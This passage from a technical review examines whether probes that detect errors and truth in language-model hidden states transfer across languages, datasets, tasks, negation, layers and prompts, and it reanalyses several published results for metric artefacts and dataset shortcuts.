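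The six models tested included Arabic-focused ones, such as Silma 9B, and multilingual ones, such as Phi-4-mini and Aya-23-8B. The models wrote their own answers, and GPT-4o labelled these by comparing them with reference answers. A human annotator who had not seen GPT-4o's labels agreed with 91% of them in a sample of 180.

The detector is a small neural network that takes as input how much the hidden state and the attention pattern change between layers, along with statistics on the output probabilities. It does not read hidden states directly and has no correctness direction in the usual sense, so the results concern a somewhat different signal. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the six models.

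| Trained on | Tested on | What changed | Transfer score | In-domain score on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, English | TruthfulQA, Arabic | Language | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| TruthfulQA, Arabic | TruthfulQA, English | Language | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| TruthfulQA, Arabic | HalluScore | Dataset | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| HalluScore | TruthfulQA, Arabic | Dataset | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| TruthfulQA, English | HalluScore | Both | 0.65 | 0.68 |
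| HalluScore | TruthfulQA, English | Both | 0.59 | 0.72 |

Performance fell by about 0.13 on average when only the language changed, even though the questions were the same. When only the dataset changed, it fell by 0.07 in one direction and not at all in the other. The drop across languages is more striking because Alansari and colleagues rescaled the inputs separately for each language, so that every input had the same distribution in both. This rescaling removes simple differences, such as the lower output probabilities in Arabic, but it requires a batch of answers in the new language, which need not be labelled.

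The averages hide large differences between models. Silma's detector scored 0.79 when trained and tested on Arabic TruthfulQA, but 0.43 when trained on English and tested on Arabic. Phi-4-mini's detector scored 0.78 in both cases. Alansari and colleagues attribute the difference to training data, since models trained on many languages may represent them more similarly. Comparing six models is not enough to confirm this explanation, because they also differ in size and design.

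The small gain on HalluScore probably comes from a shortage of correct answers there, judging by the F1 scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged answers that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong answers that are flagged). A detector that flags everything gets $F_1 = 2p/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the share of wrong answers, so when most answers are wrong, a detector can get a high F1 even if it can't tell correct answers from wrong ones.

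Phi-4-mini's HalluScore detector had an F1 of 0.9777 in all six training runs. A detector that flagged all 206 test answers as wrong would get exactly this score if 197 of them were wrong. The detector's AUROC of 0.57 would then depend on how it ranked just nine correct answers, and its training data would also have contained few correct answers. The same calculation gives 45 correct answers out of 193 on Arabic TruthfulQA, which is better for training. The HalluScore results are therefore weak evidence that changing the dataset does little harm.

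Translation keeps the questions the same, but a model writes different answers in Arabic and gets different questions wrong, so part of the detector's drop in performance across languages may come from a different mix of errors.

### Answers based on a supplied document

In tasks based on a supplied document, an error is usually a claim that the document does not support. In 2023, CH-Wang and colleagues trained detectors on equal amounts of data from Llama 2 13B's news summaries, dialogue replies and restaurant descriptions, then tested each detector on the other two tasks. The table shows F1 scores. "Random flagging" means flagging answers by chance at whatever rate gives the best F1.

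| Tested on | Random flagging | Trained on one other task | Trained on both other tasks | Trained on the same task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.43 | 0.67 and 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Dialogue replies | 0.79 | 0.84 and 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.71 | 0.06 and 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.86 |

CH-Wang and colleagues found that transferred detectors kept most of their advantage over random flagging on news summaries, but none outperformed random flagging on restaurant descriptions. Their conclusion that the detectors did not generalise between tasks is right for restaurant descriptions and nearly right for dialogue, but not for news summaries.

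The detector trained on summaries had an F1 score of 0.06 on restaurant descriptions, so it must have missed nearly all the errors in them. Only 28% of the summaries contained an error, compared with 54% of the restaurant descriptions, so the detector may have learned to flag too rarely. F1 does not show whether it would have separated correct from incorrect answers well with a different threshold.

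The detectors trained on edited errors scored 0.71 on the model's own restaurant descriptions, again no better than random flagging. Detectors trained on the model's own errors scored 0.94 on edited descriptions but only 0.17 on edited summaries.

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, compared several kinds of detector on RAGTruth, a dataset of model responses in which human annotators marked unsupported claims. The responses include answers to questions, news summaries and descriptions of businesses based on structured data. The researchers then tested the detectors on the models' answers to questions from SQuAD, which pairs each question with a Wikipedia passage.

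For Llama 2 7B, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.51 on SQuAD when trained on all of RAGTruth and 0.69 when trained on SQuAD itself. For a random forest, the two scores were 0.50 and 0.66. Training on only the question-answering part of RAGTruth also gave 0.51 on SQuAD, even though that part, like SQuAD, asks a model to answer from a short passage. Training on SQuAD and testing on RAGTruth's questions gave 0.51 as well. Results for Llama 3 8B were similar.

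The figure of 0.51 may be too low. Most of Dubanowska and colleagues' AUROCs for logistic regression are almost identical to the recall they report next to them, which would happen if they calculated AUROC from yes-or-no verdicts instead of the detector's scores. Suppose two correct answers have scores of 0.9 and 0.8 and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.6. The ranking is perfect, so the AUROC is 1.0. But with a threshold of 0.5, the detector classifies all four as correct, and an AUROC calculated from those verdicts is 0.5. Some of the apparent loss on SQuAD could therefore come from a misplaced threshold. This probably doesn't explain all of it, because Azaria and Mitchell's detector, whose AUROCs do not follow this pattern, reached only 0.55.

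The tests between RAGTruth's three tasks are weaker evidence about transfer because the detectors barely worked to begin with. For Llama 2 7B, logistic regression scored between 0.56 and 0.60 on the task it was trained on and averaged 0.52 on the others. A detector trained on all three tasks together reached 0.80, but it could have done so partly by recognizing the task from the last hidden state, since data-to-text responses contain far more errors than the rest. Llama 3 8B allows a better test because a random forest trained on its question answering scored 0.74 on that task. Random forests trained on data-to-text writing and on summaries scored 0.63 and 0.61 on the same questions, so some of the signal transferred.

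A more recent study had better results with RAGTruth. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, had one model read responses that other models had written, and trained a probe on the reader's hidden states. They used four different readers. The probes scored 0.88 to 0.89 on RAGTruth's own test set. They then tested the probes on HaluEval without any further training:

- On question answering they scored 0.84 to 0.94, which for three of the four readers was higher than on RAGTruth's questions.
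- On dialogue, which RAGTruth does not contain, they scored 0.68 to 0.80.
- On summaries they scored 0.64 to 0.70, down from 0.77 to 0.84 on RAGTruth's summaries.

A detector can therefore transfer well between two question-answering datasets and poorly between two summary datasets. Rathmayr and colleagues used supplied answers, whose errors may be easier to spot than a model's own. Their averaging of the hidden states over the whole response could also have helped. Dubanowska and colleagues used only the last token. In separate tests on RAGTruth, averaging raised the AUROC by at least 0.07 over using a single token. Rathmayr and colleagues also compressed the hidden states to 512 numbers before fitting the detector, which improved the score on held-out responses by 0.03 to 0.10. They did not test whether either choice improves transfer to HaluEval.

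### Intermediate answers in long reasoning

Reasoning models often reach an answer and then try another approach before they finish. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, asked whether one can tell from hidden states which of these intermediate answers are correct. They used five models that DeepSeek trained on reasoning produced by its R1 model, and QwQ-32B, which Alibaba's Qwen team trained with reinforcement learning.

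They split each chain of reasoning wherever the model wrote words such as "wait" or "alternatively", and had Gemini 2.0 Flash extract and label the answer in each part. The probe's input was the last layer's hidden state at the end of each part. Three of the datasets contain mathematics problems. GSM8K is the easiest, MATH is harder, and AIME comes from a difficult competition. KnowLogic contains logic puzzles. The table shows the AUROCs for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and, below them, the length of the parts and the share of correct answers.

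| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| *Average length in tokens* | 328 | 615 | 1,652 | 1,080 |
| *Share of answers correct* | 71% | 77% | 35% | 44% |

Transfer between GSM8K and MATH was nearly perfect. The GSM8K probe did much worse on logic puzzles, but even a probe trained on the puzzles reached only 0.67 there. The logic probe lost 0.05 on GSM8K and 0.10 on MATH. On AIME it scored 0.81, about the same as a probe trained on AIME (0.80). Logic puzzles and AIME problems both lead to long attempts that are mostly wrong, so the logic probe's AIME score may reflect that similarity more than the subject matter. The AIME test set also has only 30 problems.

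Transfer from logic to mathematics was stronger in some larger models. The logic probe scored 0.83 on GSM8K and 0.89 on MATH in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 0.84 and 0.87 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Size alone does not explain this, because QwQ-32B's logic probe scored 0.81 on MATH but only 0.61 on GSM8K. QwQ-32B also had the clearest failure within mathematics, where its MATH probe scored 0.55 on GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues' tables for these models repeat the 8-billion-parameter model's in-domain scores, so they do not show how much performance each probe lost in transfer.

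A probe with a good AUROC could give unreliable probabilities. On MATH, the MATH probe's estimates for the Llama 8B model differed from the actual share of correct answers by an average of 0.03. On AIME the difference rose to 0.28, although the AUROC was still 0.76.

Part of the transfer probably comes from question difficulty, since a probe can score well by detecting easy problems even if it can't tell a right attempt from a wrong one on the same problem. Zhang and colleagues found that a probe given only the first tenth of an attempt was 65% accurate on MATH, compared with 79% at the end. The early accuracy could come from difficulty, but the later improvement must come from the attempt itself. Comparing only attempts at the same problem would separate the effect of difficulty from that of the attempt.

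*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* found less transfer. Its detectors were trained on competition mathematics and were close to chance on science questions. The test used whole chains of reasoning, and the answer format changed to multiple-choice along with the subject. Detectors did transfer to KnowLogic, which is also multiple-choice, so a change of format doesn't always prevent transfer.

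### Separating topic from format, length and error rate

None of these studies changed only the topic. In Vaddi and Vaddi's study, the move from trivia to law also replaced free-text answers with a choice of five options. In Zhang and colleagues' study, moving from GSM8K to AIME made each attempt five times as long and halved the share of correct answers.

A change in the error rate does not affect AUROC if the scores of correct answers and the scores of wrong answers each keep the same distribution. It does change F1 and calibration, so it could explain the F1 of 0.06 on restaurant descriptions but not, by itself, a fall in AUROC from 0.78 to 0.56. In practice, however, error rates usually rise because the questions are harder, and harder questions can produce different kinds of errors.

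Response length can be a shortcut for detecting errors in one task but not in another. In Rathmayr and colleagues' test data, response length alone detected unsupported answers with an AUROC of 0.71 in question answering but 0.48 in data-to-text writing. Their probe depended very little on length, since its AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.881 when they compared only responses of similar length.

Topic and format are harder to separate, but an experiment could separate them by asking law and science questions both as multiple choice and as free text. Researchers would train a detector on multiple-choice law questions and test it on the other three combinations. If the error signal differs between law and science, the detector should work on free-text law questions and fail on multiple-choice science questions. If the detector relies on format, the opposite should happen.

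## Controlled experiments with true and false statements

Real question sets differ in many ways at once, so when a probe fails to transfer between them, it is hard to tell why. Researchers who write their own true and false statements can change one thing, such as adding the word "not", and test whether a probe still works. These probes classify statements the model reads, not answers it wrote, so the results are only indirect evidence about error detection. The experiments can show what makes a probe fail when the model has the relevant knowledge, but not how often probes fail for the same reason on a model's own mistakes.

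### Negation

Azaria and Mitchell's classifier worked on topics absent from its training, which suggested that it had found a general sign of truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested this in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* by negating statements. For example, "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which takes the same knowledge to judge but has the opposite label. They rebuilt the classifier, a small neural network, for LLaMA 30b, using the hidden states at the last word of each statement from three of the model's 60 layers. The training data contained only non-negated statements about other topics. About half the test statements were true, so guessing would give roughly 50% accuracy.

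| Layer | Facts, plain | Facts, negated | Companies, plain | Companies, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81% | 37% | 74% | 43% |
| 56 | 82% | 37% | 77% | 46% |
| 60 | 83% | 41% | 72% | 56% |

Five of the six scores on negated statements are below chance. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the plain versions of the test statements to the training data, along with negated statements about the other topic. Accuracy rose, but only to between 53% and 63%. But in the test on scientific facts, just 550 of roughly 16,600 training statements were negated, so a probe could fit its training data well while getting most of the negated ones wrong. The experiment shows that a few negated examples are not enough, but it doesn't show that the hidden states contain no usable signal.

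They also tried contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without truth labels. The training data are pairs of a statement and its negation, and the probe is rewarded for assigning each pair confident probabilities that add up to one. At the last layer, the probe gave plain statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. It had learned to detect negation, which satisfies the training objective perfectly, and was 55% accurate at telling true statements from false ones.

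Levinstein and Herrmann argue that in any dataset people can label reliably, many properties coincide with truth, such as being true and free of negation, or being true and commonly believed. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark suggest that probes may detect close association, such as that between "Beijing" and "China". For plain statements about cities, the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to a statement had a correlation of 0.85 with its truth. For negated statements, the correlation was −0.63, because the model still assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that detects association would therefore tend to rank false negated statements above true ones.

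But the probes cannot be detecting only how probable a text is. Marks and Tegmark trained other probes to separate likely from unlikely text that made no factual claims, and these did worse than chance on some of the true-or-false datasets. Training on statements together with their opposites helped, even when the opposites contained no negation. Probes trained on both "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" were over 95% accurate on statements about Spanish translations in the two larger models, which had 13 and 70 billion parameters.

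Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses these directions. They subtracted the mean hidden state for false statements from the mean for true ones, using plain and negated statements about cities, and added the difference to LLaMA-2-13B's hidden states while it processed false translations. This moved the model's true-or-false output 85% of the way from its usual value for false statements to its usual value for true ones. The direction from logistic regression moved it 33% of the way, although both probes classified the translations about equally well.

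### A general direction and one that flips

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negated statements with two truth directions. One points from false to true in every statement. The other does so in plain statements but points from true to false in negated ones. They approximate the hidden state of a statement in dataset $i$ as

$$h \approx \mu_i + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

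where $\mu_i$ is the dataset's average hidden state, $\tau$ is $+1$ for true statements and $-1$ for false ones, and $p$ is $+1$ for plain statements and $-1$ for negated ones. The general direction is $t_G$ and the flipping one is $t_P$. Least squares gives both.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, with $t_G = (1, 0)$ and $t_P = (0, 2)$. After the average is subtracted, the four kinds of statement are centred on the points below. A difference-of-means probe trained on plain statements has the direction $(1, 2)$, which is $t_G + t_P$. One trained on both plain and negated statements has the direction $(1, 0)$, because the second number averages to zero.

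| Statement | Centre | Score, trained on plain only | Score, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, true | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Plain, false | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Negated, true | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Negated, false | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The score of a true negated statement is $1 \times 1 + 2 \times (-2) = -3$, so the first probe ranks negated statements backwards. The outcome depends on the length of $t_P$. If that length is $r$ and $t_G$ has length 1, a true negated statement scores $1 - r^2$. Adding independent bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each number gives these AUROCs for the probe trained on plain statements:

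| Length of $t_P$ | Plain | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

A probe trained on both kinds of statements scores 0.92 everywhere. When $t_P$ is long, ignoring it lowers the score on plain statements, so training only on plain statements would not lead a probe to ignore it.

Bürger and colleagues estimated $t_G$ and $t_P$ in LLaMA3-8B from five topics and tested them on a sixth. Classifying by $t_G$ was accurate for both plain and negated statements, while classifying by $t_P$ was accurate for plain statements but wrong about nearly every negated one. Logistic regression also did well when its training data included negated statements, averaging 94.5% accuracy on unseen topics, but it fell to 70% on statements joined by "and" or "or". Their own method, which builds on $t_G$, reached 75% on these statements, so a change of grammar still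 reduced accuracy considerably.

They also tested the model's own replies in role-play scenarios, such as an estate agent hiding a termite problem. Their method correctly classified about 95% of 104 clear lies and truthful replies, compared with about 79% for logistic regression. This test is closer to error detection than the others, but a model playing the estate agent has the truth in its prompt, unlike one answering a trivia question from memory.

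After the team removed both directions from the training data, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. Some features therefore correlate with truth only within one topic, and a probe trained on a single topic may rely on them.

Transfer also varies with the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes worked on none of the topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B, and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The type of probe made little difference in the more capable models, so Bao and colleagues attribute the failures to the model. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success and tested only one layer per model, between a third and two-fifths of the way through the network.

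### Layers and types of task

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi trained linear probes at every layer and varied the number of steps needed to check a statement, a factor most earlier work had not controlled. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. The factual tasks all use the locations of cities, so harder tasks need more processing but not more obscure knowledge.

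| Task | What checking it requires | Example (some reworded) |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| F1 | One fact and a negation | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
| F2 | Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. |
| F3 | Counting over two cities | Exactly two of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| F4 | Counting over five cities | Exactly two of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
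| F5 | Two counts over six cities | Exactly two of these are in Germany and one is in Greece: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin, Boston. |
| A1 | One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52. |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48. |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13. |

False equations were off by at most 10, so that a wrong result would not look obviously wrong.

Probes trained and tested on the same task became nearly perfect in early to middle layers for F0 to F3. For F4, F5 and the arithmetic tasks, probes could detect truth only in much later layers. F3 probably behaves like the simpler tasks because a model can check two cities separately without counting. No single layer is best for every task, so comparing recall and arithmetic at a fixed layer may favour one of them.

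Probes with high in-domain scores could still transfer poorly. Probes trained on F0 were almost perfect on F0 from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 they ranked the negated sentences of F1 in almost exactly the wrong order, with an AUROC near 0. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same data worked on both F0 and F1.

Poulis and colleagues then measured how much of the variation between true and false statements each of Bürger and colleagues' directions explained. At layer 7, the flipping direction explained about 38% and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more. Because variance grows with the square of length, the flipping direction was about twice as long as the general one at layer 7, as in the worked example, and about the same length at layer 12. By the example's reasoning, the probes should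 reverse their rankings at layer 7, perform at chance at layer 12 and transfer successfully at later layers, which is roughly what happened.

Bürger and colleagues analysed layer 12 because true and false statements were furthest apart there, but this separation does not measure whether a direction transfers. Poulis and colleagues therefore argue that the pair of equally important directions reflects a transitional stage of the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions. Marks and Tegmark had already seen something similar in LLaMA-2-13B, where the axes separating true from false in plain and negated statements pointed in opposite directions in early layers, then were at right angles, and finally aligned.

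The objection limits the claim of universality, but the explanation of the failure still holds. A probe trained on plain sentences mixes the two directions in proportions that depend on the layer. The objection also makes the finding more useful in practice, because probing a deeper layer may remove the problem without negated training data.

### More steps

Even at the deeper layer 25, F0 probes still transferred poorly to the harder tasks F4 and F5, though they transferred well to negation, conjunction and the two-city task. Training on F3, a somewhat harder task than F0, made little difference. The F3 probe scored 0.57 on F4, while a probe trained on F4 scored 0.82, so the hidden states contained a signal about counting statements that the F3 probe did not detect.

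The in-domain score also fell once counting became necessary. It was close to 1.0 with two cities, dropped when the list grew to three, and changed little with four or five. Longer sentences probably didn't cause the drop, because the score should then have kept falling as more cities were added.

Arithmetic followed the same pattern. Probes trained on one operation did much worse on two and worse still on three, and probes trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three. But the one-operation probe averaged 0.96 on F0, F1 and F2, so replacing equations with sentences about cities lowered scores less than adding a second operation did. A shortcut is unlikely to explain such good transfer, because "37 + 15 = 52" and "The city of Paris is in France" have almost no wording in common. The result suggests that simple facts and simple sums share part of a truth signal.

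The hardest tasks may offer little signal to transfer. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could judge these statements correctly in their output, and working out (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) without writing down any steps is hard for a small model. They also had only 700 training equations per task for hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so more data might raise the arithmetic scores. An error detector for worked solutions faces an easier problem here because the text includes the intermediate results.

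These experiments vary the difficulty while keeping the kind of truth the same. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* instead compares different kinds of truth, such as factual and logical, at similar difficulty.

### Asking the model to judge

In most of these studies, the model only reads a statement. Poulis and colleagues repeated their tests with the question "Is the following correct?" before the statement and the word "Answer:" after it. The truth directions for F0, F1 and F2 were almost at right angles to those found without the question. Probes trained on bare statements performed much worse at certain layers when tested with the question, though the arithmetic probes declined less.

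Differently worded prompts asking the model to judge truth produced similar directions. Training and testing probes with such a prompt improved transfer in some cases. The average score of one-operation arithmetic probes on F0 to F2 rose from 0.96 to 1.0, and that of two-operation probes, which had transferred weakly, rose to 0.96. Transfer to F4 and F5 stayed low under every prompt and in all four models tested. In the Gemma models, the gain was instead in probes trained on counting and tested on simple facts.

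In controls run by Poulis and colleagues, changing the final colon to a full stop made almost no difference. Replacing the question with "Green table running bright" or "Read the following sentence" also shifted the directions, but less, and did not improve transfer. When they kept the question but dropped "Answer", the directions were again close to those for bare statements. The effect therefore seems to require both the question and a point at which the model is about to reply. A probe at that point may be detecting the model's upcoming "yes" or "no", which would be similar for equations and cities.

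Probe results also depend on the text around a statement. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that context that should not affect a sentence's truth still moved the sentence considerably along the directions that probes had found. Results also vary with the token a probe reads. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), a truth probe was tested on models playing personas that contradict known facts. It scored 0.63 when it read the last token of the statement and 0.90 when it read the marker that ends the model's turn. On a different test, where the persona's beliefs and the facts diverge, the same change lowered its score from 0.62 to 0.47.

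### Changes of wording

A probe may fail on reworded text because the direction it learned no longer separates true from false statements, or because the hidden states themselves no longer separate them. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, isolated the second cause by training and testing new probes on the altered text. They tested ten models on true and false statements from four datasets, which they altered by adding typos or stray punctuation, reordering clauses ("Much to learn, you still have"), translating them into French and Spanish, or negating them.

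For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's original statements. Typos, altered punctuation and unusual word order lowered the AUROC roughly in line with the text's probability under the model. Translation lowered it more than its effect on probability would predict. The AUROC fell just as steeply on questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form, so the decline was not limited to facts the model had learned poorly.

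Haller and colleagues conclude that models store knowledge shallowly, in a form tied to familiar wording. Part of the decline may simply come from machine translation errors and from typos in names that hide which person or place a statement is about. In Alansari and colleagues' study, detectors trained on a model's own Arabic answers performed no worse in Arabic than English detectors did in English.

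Negation was the exception, in that retrained probes separated true from false negated statements as well as plain ones. The failure Levinstein and Herrmann reported therefore came from the trained probe, not the hidden states. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the training examples never distinguish the true answer from the answer the context prescribes. A probe trained on them can fail later even though truth remains linearly recoverable.

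Haller and colleagues left out paraphrases because they are hard to generate reliably. The evidence on paraphrases conflicts. In *The Confidence Manifold*, probes trained on original answers scored 0.93 on reworded answers to new questions, but the rewording only added phrases such as "To be precise". *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that scores fell from nearly 1.0 to between 0.52 and 0.59 when the questions were paraphrased. Its models had been fine-tuned on wrong answers, so they are a poor guide to ordinary models. Swapping a few words also lowered scores as much as translating a question into another language and back. If wording were the cause, the heavier changes should have lowered scores more, so something else about the paraphrased set may be responsible.

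### Failures that a different layer or prompt could fix

The reversed ranking of negated sentences is the clearest case of a failure caused by the choice of layer, since it disappears a few layers later in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Some of the failures that Bao and colleagues found in smaller models might also disappear in later layers. Levinstein and Herrmann's result needs another explanation, because they already read late layers (52 to 60 of 60). Their model was older, their probe was non-linear, and their statements were more varied than those built from a single template about cities. Any of these differences could matter, and testing them would mean changing one at a time on the same model.

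Prompts explain some of the weak transfer from arithmetic to simple facts. Neither prompts nor deeper layers restored transfer to counting, and the losses from typos and translation also look hard to avoid with either. When Haller and colleagues asked the models directly whether each statement was true, with six worked examples in the prompt, the resulting probabilities in Llama 3.1 8B deteriorated faster than the probes did.

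Reading from early layers is unlikely to explain why error detectors transfer poorly. Azizian and colleagues read only late layers, well past the point where the ranking of negated sentences recovered. Orgad and colleagues' results could still be affected, because the truth of arithmetic statements appears only in late layers. They chose the layer to suit the test dataset, and a layer that suits trivia may come too early for a detector to learn much from arithmetic.

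## Tests of whether the detectors learned dataset shortcuts

Researchers test whether detectors rely on shortcuts by measuring how well a simple rule predicts errors without hidden states. They also change the training data so that a suspected shortcut stops working, then check whether transfer improves.

### A rule based only on the type of task

RAGTruth mixes question answering, summaries and data-to-text writing (business descriptions). Dubanowska and colleagues built a rule that flags all of the dataset's data-to-text responses as unsupported, and no others. On Llama 2 7B's responses, the rule did about as well as published detectors.

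| Method | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Task-type rule | The type of task | 0.712 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's detector | Hidden states | 0.704 |
| Semantic entropy probe | Hidden states | 0.714 |
| ReDeEP, by token | Attention and feed-forward layers | 0.732 |
| ReDeEP, by passage | Attention and feed-forward layers | 0.746 |

A semantic entropy probe predicts how much the meaning of a model's answers would vary if it were asked the same question repeatedly. ReDeEP estimates how much a response relies on the supplied document and how much on what the model learned in training.

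The rule works because error rates differ between tasks. Annotators found unsupported claims in 86% of Llama 2 7B's data-to-text responses, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. The gap is wider in the test set. The paper's precision and recall figures imply that each task had 150 test responses, and that 123 were unsupported in data-to-text, 52 in question answering and 51 in summarization.

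That makes 226 unsupported and 224 supported responses, or 50,624 pairs. In 123 × 197 = 24,231 of them, the unsupported response comes from data-to-text and the supported one does not, so the rule ranks them correctly. It ranks 103 × 27 = 2,781 pairs incorrectly and ties on the other 23,612. Counting each tie as half a correct pair gives an AUROC of (24,231 + 11,806)/50,624 = 0.712, which matches the published figure. Within any single task, every pair is a tie, so the rule scores 0.50.

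Merging tasks also hides differences between detectors. If a detector ranks all data-to-text responses above the others and gets a share $A$ of the tied pairs right, its AUROC is about $0.479 + 0.466A$. Raising $A$ from 0.5 to 0.6 therefore moves the merged score only from 0.71 to 0.76. ReDeEP's token version scored 0.732 on the merged data but 0.64 on question answering, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on data-to-text. Logistic regression on hidden states generally did better on single tasks. With the best layer for each case, it scored 0.64 to 0.69 on single tasks and 0.80 on all three together.

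Data-to-text prompts contain JSON, a format for structured data, and a logistic regression on Llama 2 7B's last hidden state identified these prompts perfectly. A probe could therefore easily learn the shortcut, but this result doesn't show how much each detector relied on it.

Detectors trained on all of RAGTruth scored near chance on SQuAD, and so did detectors trained only on RAGTruth's question answering, where task type could not have helped. If the first group had learned only to recognise JSON, which SQuAD doesn't contain, that would explain its score but not the second group's. The task-type shortcut therefore explains the inflated scores on RAGTruth better than it explains the poor transfer.

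### Shortcuts within a single dataset

Error rates can also vary between groups of questions in one dataset. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* found that Llama 3 8B answered nearly all questions correctly in some domains of ParaRel, a set of factual questions, and nearly none in others. A probe that recognises the domain can therefore predict most errors. Other datasets, including HotpotQA, mix two-option questions with open ones, and guessing succeeds far more often when there are only two options. Incomplete answer keys can create a similar shortcut. If the key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, the answer "mathematics" counts as an error, and a probe can learn which kinds of question have incomplete keys.

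These patterns depend on the mix of questions, so there is no reason to expect them in another dataset. The paper estimates their effect by measuring how well information about the question alone predicts correctness and subtracting this from the detector's score. The subtraction assumes that the two contributions are additive. If a model knows little history and its hidden states reflect each gap, the question's domain and the hidden states provide some of the same information, so the subtraction removes some of the real signal.

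Other comparisons suggest that question features account for much of a high in-domain score. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, a hidden-state probe was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best predictor that used the prompt and the question's difficulty category. On obscure questions, the probe was 2.5 points less accurate. Both differences were within the noise. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined models that pass text through the same layers several times. Across questions, predictions from hidden states at the start of an answer were no better than those of a language model fine-tuned to use the visible text.

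Datasets that supply the answers introduce further shortcuts. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on six datasets, four of which put both a correct and a false answer in the prompt. On HaluEval, one of those four, a baseline that compared only the wording of the answers reached an AUROC of 0.98. It scored about 0.50 on the two datasets of freely written responses.

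On HaluBench, one of the freely written datasets, Azaria and Mitchell's detector and another supervised probe still scored about 0.91, so differences in wording do not explain everything a probe can detect. But HaluBench covers several subjects, and unequal error rates between them could raise the score, as they did on RAGTruth. On RAGTruth, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but Hussain and Kantarcioglu used only 500 of its responses. That may be too few, since Rathmayr and colleagues' probes reached 0.88 on the same dataset.

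### Labels that answer length and style cannot predict

Bhandari and colleagues tried to remove shortcuts based on the answer by changing what the probe has to predict. They had three small models answer TriviaQA questions, sampled 32 answers per question, and marked each one correct or wrong. They then made two copies of every answer, added the word "True" to one and "False" to the other, and labelled each copy by whether the added word was right about the answer. For the question about the capital of Connecticut, the four classes look like this:

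| Answer | Added word | Is the added word right? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartford (correct) | True | Yes | 1 |
| Hartford (correct) | False | No | 0 |
| New Haven (wrong) | True | No | 0 |
| New Haven (wrong) | False | Yes | 1 |

The probe predicts the label from the hidden state at the added word, whereas an ordinary error detector uses the hidden state at the answer's last token to predict whether the answer is correct.

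Suppose 70% of short answers are correct but only 30% of long ones. With ordinary labels, a probe that detects only length can be right 70% of the time. With the new labels, every short answer appears once with label 1 and once with label 0, and so does every long answer, so length alone gives 50%. The same goes for style, phrasing and the difficulty of the question. The added word is no help by itself either, because the four classes are equally large. If $z$ is the label, $q$ the question, $a$ the answer and $t$ the added word, then

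$$P(z=1\mid q,a)=0.5 \quad\text{and}\quad P(z=1\mid t)=0.5$$

To beat chance, a probe must combine information about the answer with the added word.

Bhandari and colleagues trained small neural networks on TriviaQA with each kind of label and tested them on HaluEval and PopQA. They chose the layer using TriviaQA alone. They took only the questions from HaluEval and had the models write their own answers, which avoids the problem of supplied answers. The table gives AUROCs.

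| Model | Test dataset | Ordinary labels | Four-class labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b-it | TriviaQA (in-domain) | 0.769 | 0.759 | −0.010 |
| | HaluEval | 0.654 | 0.745 | +0.091 |
| | PopQA | 0.541 | 0.653 | +0.111 |
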